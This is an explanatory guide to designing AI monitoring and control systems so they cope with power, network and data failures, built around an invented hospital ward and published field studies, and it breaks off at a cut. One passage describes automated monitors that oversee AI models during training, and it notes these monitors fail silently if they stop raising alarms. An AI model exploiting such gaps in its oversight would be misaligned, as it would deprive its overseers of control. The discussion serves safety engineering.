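# AI monitoring and control systems during power, network and data failures: how to design, staff and approve them

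## What can fail in an AI monitoring or control system

An *oversight system* watches a process, a patient, a machine or a piece of software, and warns someone or intervenes when it detects trouble. Hospitals use them to catch patients who get worse between a nurse's rounds, utilities use them to predict equipment faults, and AI companies use them to check what their own models do during training. In many newer systems, a machine-learning model estimates from measurements whether something is wrong.

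Most of these systems need electricity, a network connection and sufficiently recent data, and they seldom lose all three at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that partial failure is more common than total failure once sensing, computing and control are spread over several machines and sites. Partial failure is also harder to notice, because the screens may stay on while the system works without everything it needs or stops issuing warnings altogether. When few warnings are expected, staff can mistake their absence for a sign that nothing is wrong.

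### An invented hospital

The running example from here on is a district hospital with 40 beds. The hospital and its figures are invented. Wireless sensors on the patients send vital signs every 5 minutes to a remote AI model, through a gateway on the ward and over a mobile network. The model alerts the nurses when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Mains power is up 95% of the time, the mobile link 92% and the remote service 99.5%. Over a 30-day month, that means about 36 hours without mains power, 58 hours without the link and just under 4 hours without the model, and some of those hours may overlap. The sensors and the gateway have 4 hours of battery. Two nurses work at night, so each has 20 patients when every bed is full.

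A service at Rijnstate hospital in the Netherlands is a close real counterpart. *The value of Continuous Remote Monitoring in Clinical Decision Making* (Jansen, Berends and colleagues, 2026) studied 213 patients there who went home on the day of their weight-loss surgery with a sensor on the chest. The sensor sent five-minute averages of heart and breathing rate to a cloud server, and nurses followed them on a dashboard. Two important differences are that the patients were at home and that the alerts came from fixed limits, not an AI model. The parts of the system before and after the model are much the same, though, and the study gives numbers for several of them.

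### One warning, link by link

Suppose a patient on the hypothetical ward starts to bleed internally at two in the morning, after surgery the previous afternoon, and their heart rate climbs. Seven things have to work to bring a nurse to the bed: the sensor, its power supply, the network link, the data pipeline, the model, the alert and the nurse's response.

A dead sensor is fairly easy to spot, but a sensor can also slip, drift out of calibration or record the wrong time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* singles out gradual faults as particularly difficult, because the readings stay plausible while they lose accuracy. Loose sensors can also cause false alarms. *Challenges With Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring and Wireless Clinician Notification Systems* (Harsha, Paul and colleagues, 2019) reviews a trial in Hamilton, Canada, in which 1,030 surgical patients wore an oxygen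 probe on a finger. About 31% of them had at least one false alarm, most often because the probe had moved.

When the mains fail, the invented hospital's sensors run on batteries for up to four hours. Any battery that was not full runs out sooner, so beds drop off the system a few at a time and staff see no single, clear moment of failure. Faults elsewhere in the system can also drain batteries. Nurses surveyed in *Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless Device on a General Ward* reported that interrupted wireless connections shortened the battery life of their patients' monitors.

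The network was the least reliable link in these studies. In the Dutch cohort, 49% of heart-rate readings and 43% of breathing-rate readings never arrived. In 38% of measurements, every value was missing at once, which Jansen and colleagues take as a sign of connection trouble; the suspected causes included newly built houses and a pillow over the sensor. Hospital networks also failed. On the Canadian wards, the signal ran from probe to oximeter to transmitter, then through wireless access points and a switch to the ward's central station, and from there to a nurse's pager. A break along that route left the central station blank while the bedside oximeters kept recording. Monitors that dropped off the network had to authenticate again before they could rejoin, and their firmware handled this badly. In *Remote continuous monitoring with wireless wearable sensors in clinical practice*, bad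 Wi-Fi was the main reason two hospitals gave up their pilots.

Some devices store readings until the link returns. In *A novel digital health approach to improving global pediatric sepsis care*, wearable sensors on children in Bangladesh could hold up to 18 hours of data, and the team lost none during brief connection problems. The bedside monitors in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* also resend saved data, but data were lost when patients on wireless transport monitors went out of range. Storing readings preserves the record but doesn't prevent late warnings. If a bleeding patient's heart rate from 2 a.m. doesn't reach the model until 6 a.m., any warning based on it comes at least four hours late.

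The next part that can fail is the data pipeline, the software that receives the readings, matches them to patients, puts them in order and handles gaps. If it fills a gap by repeating the last value without flagging it, the model can't tell that a heart rate given for 2:10 was measured at 1:40. Data that are too old for the decision based on them are called *stale data*. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on controlling the computing infrastructure behind AI, proposes that the software flag every substituted value and restrict the controller's actions while the substitution lasts.

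The model itself may be unreachable or slow, and these faults are easy to log. A model that runs normally with half its inputs missing is harder to catch. One patient in the Dutch study bled after surgery, called the hospital because of worsening nausea and vomiting, and needed another operation. In the second-last hour before readmission, the patient's breathing rate was a normal 17 per minute and the heart rate was missing for unknown reasons. A model with those inputs would have had only the reassuring breathing rate to go on. For health programmes in which an algorithm makes decisions as data come in, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends monitoring whether the algorithm decided at the right times, from the right inputs and by the logic that the team had deployed, none of which can be confirmed just by checking that the server is up.

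Monitoring systems often delay alerts deliberately to reduce false alarms. The Dutch dashboard showed a notification only after three abnormal readings in a row, so at least ten minutes after the first, and longer if readings went missing in between. That delay may be acceptable when the link is healthy, but it is harder to justify when half the readings are missing. Even after the system sends an alert, a flat pager battery or a muted phone can keep it from reaching staff. A system that acts by itself relies instead on an actuator, such as a valve, pump or brake, which can stick, wear out or overheat.

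Finally, someone has to respond to the system's output. At Rijnstate, nobody watched the dashboard between 11 p.m. and 7:15 a.m.; nurses reviewed the night's readings in the morning and called patients with two or more notifications. In a survey that Jansen and colleagues ran alongside the cohort, three clinicians at one centre did not use the vital signs because they did not know where to find them. False alarms also distract staff, and the burden depends on staffing levels. Harsha and colleagues describe disrupted work and alarm fatigue even on the Canadian wards, which had one nurse for every four patients, while a night nurse in the invented hospital has five times as many.

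### Systems that warn and systems that act

The invented hospital's system only warns, but many others act, and the most serious kind of failure depends on which of these a system does. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) distinguishes more passive AI, whose recommendations engineers can put through their usual procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which directly influences control. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies for power plants, waterworks and similar sites. It urges caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

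The main danger with a system that only gives warnings is that it can fail silently. A patient monitor, for example, raises no alarm whether the patient is healthy or the link is dead. Staff who have learned to rely on the alarm have little reason to check. This happened in the control room of an Ohio utility in 2003, when the alarm software stopped working before a blackout spread across north-eastern North America.

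A system that acts can cause harm through a wrong command or an old command that stays in force. If a heart-rate reading freezes at 74, the hospital's monitoring system sends no alert. If the same reading controlled a drug pump, the pump would go on delivering a dose that suited the patient an hour ago. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that even a numerically correct command may be unsafe if the machine executes it too late.

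An acting system, unlike a warning system, can change its own behaviour as its inputs get worse. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) proposes this for driver-assistance systems whose cameras suffer from fog, glare or a blocked lens. If the camera's score is moderately poor, the car can keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead. If the score is critical, the car can notify the driver, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal-risk condition. All of these responses depend on the monitor noticing that the camera is failing, so a camera failure can still go unreported if the monitor misses it.

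Some systems fall between the two kinds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect the company's AI models during training and testing. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The software warns and people act, but pausing is the default if they remain unsure. This rule applies only after an alarm, so it would not lead to a pause if the monitors themselves failed without raising one.

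### Terms for partial failure

Engineers have names for these situations, and the names are worth keeping apart, because people who approve systems often use them loosely.

A *degraded mode* is a state in which the system still runs but lacks some of its power, connection, data or computing capacity. The invented hospital's system is in one whenever the sensors are measuring but the mobile link is down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an explicit limit on what a system may do in such a mode, rather than treating it as normal operation with somewhat worse results. People also have to know when the system is in a degraded mode, and they may not be alerted automatically. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* gives a US government definition of failover, the switch to a standby system, which says that it typically happens "without human intervention or warning".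 *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents across many machines, has the software record the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal running.

A *safe state* is a condition of the supervised process in which harm is acceptably unlikely while the fault lasts. A *fail-safe default* is the behaviour, chosen in advance, that brings the process to that state. Standing still is usually safe for a factory arm bolted to the floor, but not for a robot that is balancing or carrying a person. Driverless taxis that stopped in the streets during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 became obstacles. A hospital ward has no equivalent of stopping a machine, so the closest thing to a safe state is a nurse checking each patient often enough. The design should therefore include the number of nurses.

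A system *fails closed* if it blocks the supervised activity, or refuses to answer, when it cannot make the check. For example, a laboratory robot stays locked while its collision sensor is offline. A system *fails open* if it lets the activity continue. A safety filter on a hosted language model can fail open, in which case the application receives an answer with an error stating that its contents are not filtered. Microsoft tells developers to look for such an error in the filter's results. Neither choice is always the safe one. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, but under this definition the failure might still compromise security. For example, an electric door lock that releases in a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets thieves in.

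A *fallback* is the simpler method, automatic or manual, that takes over when the AI is unavailable. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a chain of fallbacks for a solar telescope at a remote site, from a remote language model to a smaller on-site model, then fixed rules, then a human observer. The on-site model did not yet have dedicated hardware or a proper benchmark, so that step was more a plan than a proven backup. CISA asks that any industrial process that uses AI have a way back to traditional automation or manual work, the last two steps in this chain.

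A *silent failure* raises no alarm, so people keep trusting the system. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of a building's heating and ventilation system whose monitoring logs stop after a software update, which hides later faults.

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. Two sensors are a poor backup for each other if they share a clock or a power supply. In the invented hospital, a storm that cuts the mains may also cut power to the mobile mast, so the ward loses its link in the same minute that it starts running on batteries.

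### The order of the work

To prepare an oversight system for such failures, the designer first lists everything it depends on and how each part fails. The designer can then choose what the system should do in each case, build a fallback that runs without the network, and set limits on acting on old or missing data. Some failures raise no alarm, so the designer also needs a way to detect them. The plan has to cover how work reaches people during an outage, how they stay able to do it when the AI normally does it for them, and how the system returns to normal operation. Somebody has to test the degraded modes before anyone approves the system for use.

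## Listing what the system depends on and how each part fails

The list has to cover everything that must work for a warning to reach someone who can act on it. A practical way to build it is to follow one reading from the patient to the nurse and write down what each step needs: electricity, a link, a cloud service, another data feed, a clock, a password or certificate, supplies, a person. Each entry should also record how often it fails, how long it stays down and what else goes down with it. For the invented hospital, the list might start like this.

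| Dependency | How it fails | How often and for how long | What fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power | Cuts, and voltage swings that damage chargers | About 36 hours a month | Chargers, the gateway, perhaps the mobile mast |
| Mobile link | The mast loses power, or the prepaid data run out | About 58 hours a month | Every alert from the remote model |
| Remote AI service | Provider outage or faulty update | Just under 4 hours a month | Any standby that runs the same software |
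| Patient list | Nobody enters a bed change, so readings go to the wrong name | Weekly, until someone notices | Alerts for both patients |
| Gateway clock | Resets when the battery runs flat | After each long power cut | Time stamps and the secure connection |
| Security certificate | Expires | Once a year, until someone renews it | The whole connection, even with full signal |
| Sensor patches | Late delivery | A few days a year | Beds, one at a time |
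| Technician | Leave, illness, a new job | Every night and weekend | Repairs to everything above |
| Night nurses | Both busy with one emergency | An hour or so on a bad night | The response to every alert |

The clock and the certificate belong on the list because together they can turn a power cut into a much longer outage. Suppose the mains fail for six hours, the gateway's battery runs flat and its clock restarts at the factory date. The remote service's security certificate is valid only between two dates, so a gateway with the wrong date may reject it. If it does, no data get through until someone corrects the clock, even though the power is back and the phone signal is strong. That could take until Monday if the technician has gone home for the weekend.

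The hospital needs its own measurements for the third column, because a supplier's 99.5% availability figure usually covers the supplier's servers but not the ward's link to them. A small computer on the ward can test the connection to the service every minute and log each failure, and a battery-powered logger can record mains power cuts. Both logs should include the start and end of every outage, because a monthly total doesn't show how long each one lasted or which ones overlapped. A month of logging in the dry season will miss outages caused by storms.

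### What field reports have found

Published studies of AI in places with unreliable power and networks agree that both cause problems, but they rarely measure how much. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, of which 28 reported unstable electricity or gaps in backup power, 26 reported weak or intermittent internet, and 22 reported old or inadequate hardware. These are counts of papers, so they don't show what share of sites had each problem. The review may also have counted some papers twice, because its list includes several near-identical titles with the same first author and journal but different years.

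Outside funding also belongs on the list of dependencies. The same review found that when it ended, AI systems often fell into disrepair. There was little money for maintenance, updates were hard to install and trained staff left. Twenty of the 44 studies mentioned reliance on pilots or donors. A hospital that relies on either should write down who pays for the data contract and the technician, and until when.

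Lokonon, Houetohossou and colleagues (2026), in *The use of artificial intelligence based modelling techniques*, reviewed 62 studies of infectious disease in sub-Saharan Africa. They call unreliable electricity one of the most persistent constraints on AI tools in health systems there, and mention voltage swings as well as outages. Voltage swings belong on the list because a supply can be on and still damage equipment or interrupt processing. The review gives no outage rates, and many of the studies it covers trained models on existing datasets, which would not show how a clinic's power or network behaved.

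Clinicians can name likely failures before a system is installed. Jonnalagedda-Cattin, Moukam Datchoua and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Preadoption of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis Tool*, interviewed six midwives and two gynaecologists in western Cameroon about a phone app to help detect cervical cancer. The participants tried a demonstration version that gave simulated results. They worried about internet access, the supply and quality of phones, and batteries wearing out. The planned tool could do its analysis offline, which would remove the worry about internet access but not the other two. Since nobody had used the tool on patients, the interviews help identify what to list but can't be used to estimate how often each item fails.

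Consumables belong on the list, along with cables and servers, whenever they affect what the model receives. *AI supported diagnostic innovations for impact in global women's health* (Linder, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2025) describes a working service in Kenya and Tanzania. Laboratory staff in primary-care hospitals stain cervical smears, scan them and upload the images over mobile networks for AI analysis. Results took roughly 10 to 40 minutes. Power interruptions limited the service, but so did the supply and quality of the staining chemicals. A new batch of stain often made the AI significantly less accurate, even though the developers had trained it on local samples.

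Better measurements may take some time to arrive. Innocent, Innocent and Innocent read 682 full articles for their review, *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings* (September 2026), and found 18 that met their criteria. Most of the 18 tested models on existing images. Poor connectivity was a recurring complaint, but experiments on stored images cannot measure how often uploads fail. Some of the most precise figures on lost data come from a rich country with good networks, the Netherlands, where about half of the heart-rate readings from the Dutch patients at home never arrived.

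### Rejected images in Thailand, and since

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an early and well-known study of AI in ordinary clinics. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used a Google model to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. After nurses photographed a patient's eyes, a specialist's assessment could take ten weeks, while the model could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

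The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images.

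The network caused delays too. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the connection sometimes failed altogether. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes. At one photograph per eye, uploading would account for two or three of those minutes, so the slow connection was probably only part of the problem.

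In effect, the model failed closed on every poor image, which was a defensible design choice but hard on patients without a car. The team kept the model but changed what happened after it rejected an image. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a bad photograph no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

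In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The model found 91.4% of the cases that threatened patients' sight, and the specialists found 84.8%. The trial is less informative about failed inputs, because it excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph and its referral figure of 31.5% combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The early trouble did not stop the programme. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the model had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. The announcement gives only the fastest time and has no figures for rejected images or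 lost connections.

A model can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports on a different system at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI rejected only four. A clinic that tracked only rejected images would have judged this system far more dependable than the Thai one, even though it gave results for dozens of eyes that human graders could not grade.

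Many studies leave ungradable images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 30 studies had excluded them. If a model rejects a fifth of all images and grades 90% of the rest correctly, a study that excludes the rejected images will report 90% accuracy, although the model gives a correct answer for only 72% of all images. The person who approves a system should ask for the percentage of all images it grades correctly, measured on site.

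### Scoring each failure

A finished list may have fifty entries, and someone has to decide which to deal with first. Engineers often use *failure mode and effects analysis*, which scores each way each step can fail. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies this method to an AI system that looks for tumours on a scan before a doctor interprets the result. It uses a version that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine developed for radiotherapy.

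The team first draws a map of the whole process, including the steps that people carry out. For each step it lists as many failures as it can, with the causes of each and the effect on the patient. In the first round it ignores existing safeguards, so that they don't bias the scores. Staff from several professions then give every failure three scores from 1 to 10:

- Occurrence (*O*) runs from 1 for a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases to 10 for one in more than 5%.
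- Severity (*S*) runs from 1 for no effect to 10 for a catastrophe.
- Lack of detectability (*D*) runs from 1 if staff would almost certainly catch the failure to 10 if they would probably miss it.

The product, *O* × *S* × *D*, is the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. These are some of the scores from Mercolli and colleagues' example.

| Failure | *O* | *S* | *D* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
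| Fragile model gives a wrong output | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty AI output misleads the doctor | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Doctor misreads the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Model receives unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Miscommunication leads to the wrong treatment decision | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Data arrive in the wrong format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
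| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The clinic would address the fragile model first because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment without anyone noticing the mistake. It could, for example, have a second doctor sign off each decision, and would then score the process again. If the second doctor caught enough errors to bring *D* down from 10 to 4, the product would fall from 240 to 96. The team repeats the cycle until it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

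Network failure ranks near the bottom, which is reasonable for this process because a doctor is waiting for the scan. A missing result is obvious, so *D* is 1. On the invented ward at night, nobody is waiting for a result. The mobile link is down 8% of the time, which raises *O* from 4 to 10. A missed bleed is worse than a late scan, so *S* might rise from 4 to 8. If no alarm tells the nurses that the link is down, *D* rises from 1 to 10. The product increases from 16 to 800, with detection contributing the most. A hospital that copied the published scores would rank one of its most dangerous failures near the bottom.

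Ranking failures by the product of their scores can be misleading even when every score is right. In the table, a miscommunication that could be catastrophic for a patient ranks below unsuitable input, which has half the severity score, because staff would probably catch the miscommunication. It is safer to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 separately, whatever its product.

The scores are also ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A failure that occurs in 5% of cases is 500 times as common as one that occurs in 0.01%, but its occurrence score is only ten times as high. A difference between 120 and 96 therefore means very little. Failures with equal products can also need different work. Both failures that scored 120 could be catastrophic, but one is more common and the other is harder to catch.

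Another weakness is that each row describes only one failure, so a storm that takes out the mains and the mast together would appear as two moderate entries. Mercolli and colleagues therefore pair the scores with a *fault tree*, which starts from the harm and works back through its possible causes. For the invented hospital, the harm is that a patient gets worse and nobody comes. This happens only if no alert reaches a nurse and no nurse happens to check the patient in time. Engineers call this an "and" gate, and it offers some protection because either an alert or a routine check would be enough to bring help. Below it, the missing alert has an "or" gate, because a dead sensor, a power cut, a lost link or a muted phone is enough to cause it. Mercolli and colleagues advise starting quality checks at the "or" gates, where a single fault is enough to cause the failure above it.

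### How much of the day the system works

The hospital has figures for three of the causes under that "or" gate, so it can estimate the system's *availability*, the share of time during which it can warn someone. This calculation leaves out the batteries in the sensors and gateway, so any power cut counts as stopping the system at once.

If the three failures are independent, meaning that one makes the others no more or less likely, the availabilities multiply:

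0.95 × 0.92 × 0.995 ≈ 0.87

The system works 87% of the time and is down for about 3.1 hours a day, or 94 hours in a 30-day month. Its least reliable part, the mobile link, is down for only 1.9 hours a day.

Availability is 92% if every power cut and service outage happens while the link is already down, because only the link's downtime then counts. If the failures never overlap, the lost time adds up to 13.5% and availability is 86.5%. The true figure lies between these two, and only a log with the start and end times of each failure can narrow it down.

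The estimate also depends on how the hospital measured its link. If the 92% comes from the gateway's own record, and the gateway records time without power as time without a link, the 8% already includes the power cuts. Multiplying by 0.95 would then count them twice, and the correct estimate would be 0.92 × 0.995, or about 91.5%.

All of these figures are upper limits because they cover only three entries. Adding seven more independent dependencies, each available 99% of the time, would lower the 87% figure to 81%. A long chain of fairly reliable parts can be unreliable, which is a good reason to remove a dependency where possible before paying to improve it.

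An average also doesn't show how long each gap lasts. Mains power that is up 95% of the time could fail for 5 minutes after every 95 minutes of supply, which makes 432 short cuts in a 30-day month, or it could run for 28 and a half days and then fail for 36 hours. With a reading every 5 minutes, either pattern would lose about 432 readings per patient.

A 5-minute cut would delay a warning slightly, and the ward's four-hour batteries would easily cover it. The 36-hour cut would outlast the batteries by 32 hours and leave two nurses to check 40 patients through at least one whole night. If equipment has no battery and takes 3 minutes to restart and reconnect after each cut, 432 short cuts would add almost 22 hours of downtime that the electricity company's figures would not include. So the list should give the number of outages, the typical length and the longest one on record, as well as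 the percentage.

### When one event takes out several parts

Overlapping failures reduced the chain's total downtime, because the hospital lost the same hours only once. But overlap makes a backup less useful, because a backup helps only if it works when the main part has failed.

Suppose the hospital buys a second mobile connection from another company, also available 92% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time, or about 9 minutes a day, compared with 1.9 hours for one connection. But if both companies' masts run on the same mains supply as the hospital and have no batteries, every power cut takes out both connections. The power is out 5% of the time and only the remaining failures are independent, so both connections are down about 5.1% of the time, or 73 minutes a day. The second connection still helps, but the downtime is eight times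 what it would be if the two failed independently.

Parts that are supposed to back each other up can share more than a power supply. For each pair, someone should check whether they depend on the same building, supplier, software version, certificate or technician. Two servers in different cities can both fail if they receive the same faulty update on the same night. A generator in the basement can flood along with the main switchboard. If only one technician knows how to restart both the gateway and its replacement, the site may be unable to restart either after that technician resigns.

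A storm is particularly awkward because it can increase the need for the system just when the system is most likely to be down. Injured people arrive, along with patients whose home oxygen machines have no power, and flooded roads keep some of the staff away. The ward then has more patients and fewer nurses than usual.

Suppose the system is available 87% of the time and 30 patients a month deteriorate on the ward. If they deteriorate at random times, about four of them (13%) will do so while the system is down. If patients are twice as likely to deteriorate during outages as at other times, the number rises to about seven (23%). An approver who sees only the availability figure would expect the system to be working for 26 of the 30 patients in both cases, but in the second it would be working for only 23.

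## Choosing what the system does when something fails

Someone has to choose a response to each failure on the list before the system goes into use. If the link goes down at two in the morning, the two nurses in the invented hospital will have no time to work out a response while caring for 40 patients.

Doing nothing can be a legitimate response if someone chose it on purpose. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces a NIST security control for lost communications and other failures. The control calls for alerting staff with specific instructions, which may be to do nothing, restore settings, shut down, restart or contact someone. The main options for an oversight system are these.

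| Option | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm halts when its collision sensor goes offline | The process may be unsafe when it stands still |
| Refuse and alert | A triage program gives no answer and tells staff to assess the patient | Nobody reads the message, or nobody is free |
| Hold the last command | A valve stays where it was | Conditions change and the command no longer suits them |
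| Continue with reduced authority | A controller may adjust a dose only slightly | Staff may not know which functions remain |
| Continue unchanged | A model scores patients without their breathing rates | The output looks as reliable as before |

Holding the last command needs particular care because equipment often does it by default. A motor-driven valve that loses power usually stays where it was. That may be harmless for ten minutes, but over ten hours a valve that was filling a tank at the right rate can make it overflow and flood the building.

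### Comparing the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping

The choice depends on how much harm each option is likely to do and for how long. Let *c* be the expected harm per hour if the system continues, *s* the expected harm per hour while it is stopped, and *K* the one-off harm of stopping and restarting. Over an outage of *t* hours, continuing costs *ct* and stopping costs *K* + *st*. If *c* is no greater than *s*, stopping never pays. Otherwise, stopping is better when

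*t* > *K* / (*c* − *s*)

"Stopping" here can also mean switching from the AI to a simpler method, in which case *s* is the hourly harm of using that method.

In an invented example, an AI at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose from river readings that arrive over a network. When the readings stop, the AI can keep dosing from estimates, or the plant can close its intake and supply the town from a storage tank that lasts two days. The utility scores the harm from estimated dosing at 6 points an hour. It scores closing the intake at an initial 30 points, for the call-out and the restart, plus 1 point an hour. The two options do equal harm if the outage lasts 30 / (6 − 1) = 6 hours. A two-hour outage scores 12 points if the AI continues and 32 if the plant closes its intake, while a twelve-hour outage scores 72 and 42.

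Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, and the average can mislead. Suppose nine outages in ten last one hour and the tenth lasts 40. The average is 4.9 hours, which is below the break-even time, so a utility that went by the average would always let the AI continue, and its mean loss would be 29.4 points per outage. If it always stopped the plant, the mean loss would be 34.9. A timer that lets the AI continue for six hours and then stops the plant would reduce the mean loss to 15.4. The loss from a short outage would still be 6 points, but the loss from the long one would be 100 instead of 240.

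Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. If the plant stops at the break-even time, its losses are at most twice what they would have been if its operators had known the length of the outage in advance. Operators with good outage logs can do better. In this example, any outage that lasts more than an hour will last 40 hours, so the plant should stop soon after the first hour, which lowers the mean to about 13 points.

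The harm figures are guesses, and the 6 points an hour for estimated dosing is probably the least certain. If the true figure is 2, the break-even time is 30 hours, and if it is 20, it is about an hour and a half. A utility that can't narrow the range should lean towards the shorter time, because stopping too early adds at most the 30 points of harm, while 30 hours of dosing at 20 points an hour would do 600 points of harm.

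The hourly rates also change during an outage. The estimates get worse as the river changes, and the harm of staying stopped jumps when the tank runs dry and the town has no water. The plant needs another plan before then, such as having an operator test the water and set the dose by hand. An average can also hide a small chance of disaster. The utility may decide that no saving justifies the risk of a toxic dose, and fit a limit that the AI can't exceed, whatever the result of the calculation.

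### Why a warning system needs a different answer

An acting system can do serious harm whether it continues or stops after a failure. A car that drives on without its cameras may hit someone, and one that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle, as the robotaxis in San Francisco did. A warning system's output does harm only through the people who rely on it, so the harm of continuing depends heavily on what they know. If a ward's model loses half its inputs and the nurses don't know, they may skip checks they would otherwise have made. The hospital can reduce that risk by telling them about the loss, and they can still use any alarms the model raises.

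That suggests that, by default, the ward's model should be allowed to raise an alarm while readings are missing, but not to show a patient as normal. The screen should instead mark the bed "not monitored", and a nurse should have to check the patient.

An inaccurate fallback can do more harm than having none. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software that sorts patients' written accounts of their symptoms in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. An earlier version used a keyword matcher whenever it had no AI model. On test sentences, the matcher caught only a small minority of the critical cases and sent the large majority to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere points out that nobody triages a patient again once the system has done so.

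Bayizere removed the matcher. Now, if the model is missing, fails or takes too long, the software adds nothing to the queue and staff get an error message telling them to triage the patient by hand. If the model answers with confidence below a set threshold, the patient goes behind the critical cases and ahead of the urgent ones, because a lack of information is no evidence that someone can wait. Patients never receive a message that their condition is minor. The software also will not start if its settings don't match those recorded with the model, so a mismatch is found at start-up rather than during a patient's request.

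The evidence behind this case is thin. Bayizere withholds the exact rates because the project never saved the script that produced them. No clinician has checked the urgency labels, and nobody has used KinyaMed with patients. The refusal also has a weakness, because if no one reads the error message, the patient is not in any queue.

A fallback can lower the number of critical patients caught, even though it catches some itself. In a hypothetical example, suppose that staff working alone catch 70 of every 100 critical patients. The fallback catches 20 and passes the other 80 as routine. Because staff trust it, they recheck only 8 of those 80 and catch 70% of the 8, or about 6. The total is about 26, which is 44 fewer than staff would have caught alone.

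If the fallback catches a share *a* of critical patients, staff recheck a share *r* of the rest, and they catch a share *h* of those they recheck, the total share caught is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *h*

With the figures above, staff would have to recheck 89% of the patients the fallback passed to get back to catching 70 of the 100. If they still rechecked only a tenth, the fallback itself would have to catch about 68. If they rechecked everyone it passed, the total would be 76, so even this poor tool would help slightly. The 76 may be too high, because it assumes that staff do as well with the patients the fallback missed as with patients in general. Staff and the fallback may miss the same people, such as those who describe a serious condition in mild words.

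Refusing works only if staff can take over. If they had time to assess only a third of the patients, they would catch about 23, and the poor fallback would do slightly better. A hospital that chooses to refuse and alert has to work out how many people the manual method needs and have them available at night.

### Weapons that lose contact and scanners that crash

Until 2023, a US Department of Defense directive included a clause on semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. These weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed or deteriorated, they were not to select and attack new targets on their own, but they could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

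The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) replaced that directive and dropped the clause. Under the new directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack unless it can stay within those limits without the link.

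The definitions still contain part of the old restriction. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link drops would count as autonomous, and would generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. US policy does not ban such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they are expected to be valuable partly because they could operate where communications are poor or blocked.

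This wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or human judgement. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in force.

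Software teams often choose to fail open. Their build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a working program, may include a scanner that looks for security flaws. Many pipelines let a team mark the scan as optional, so if the scanner crashes, the pipeline records the failure and builds the program anyway.

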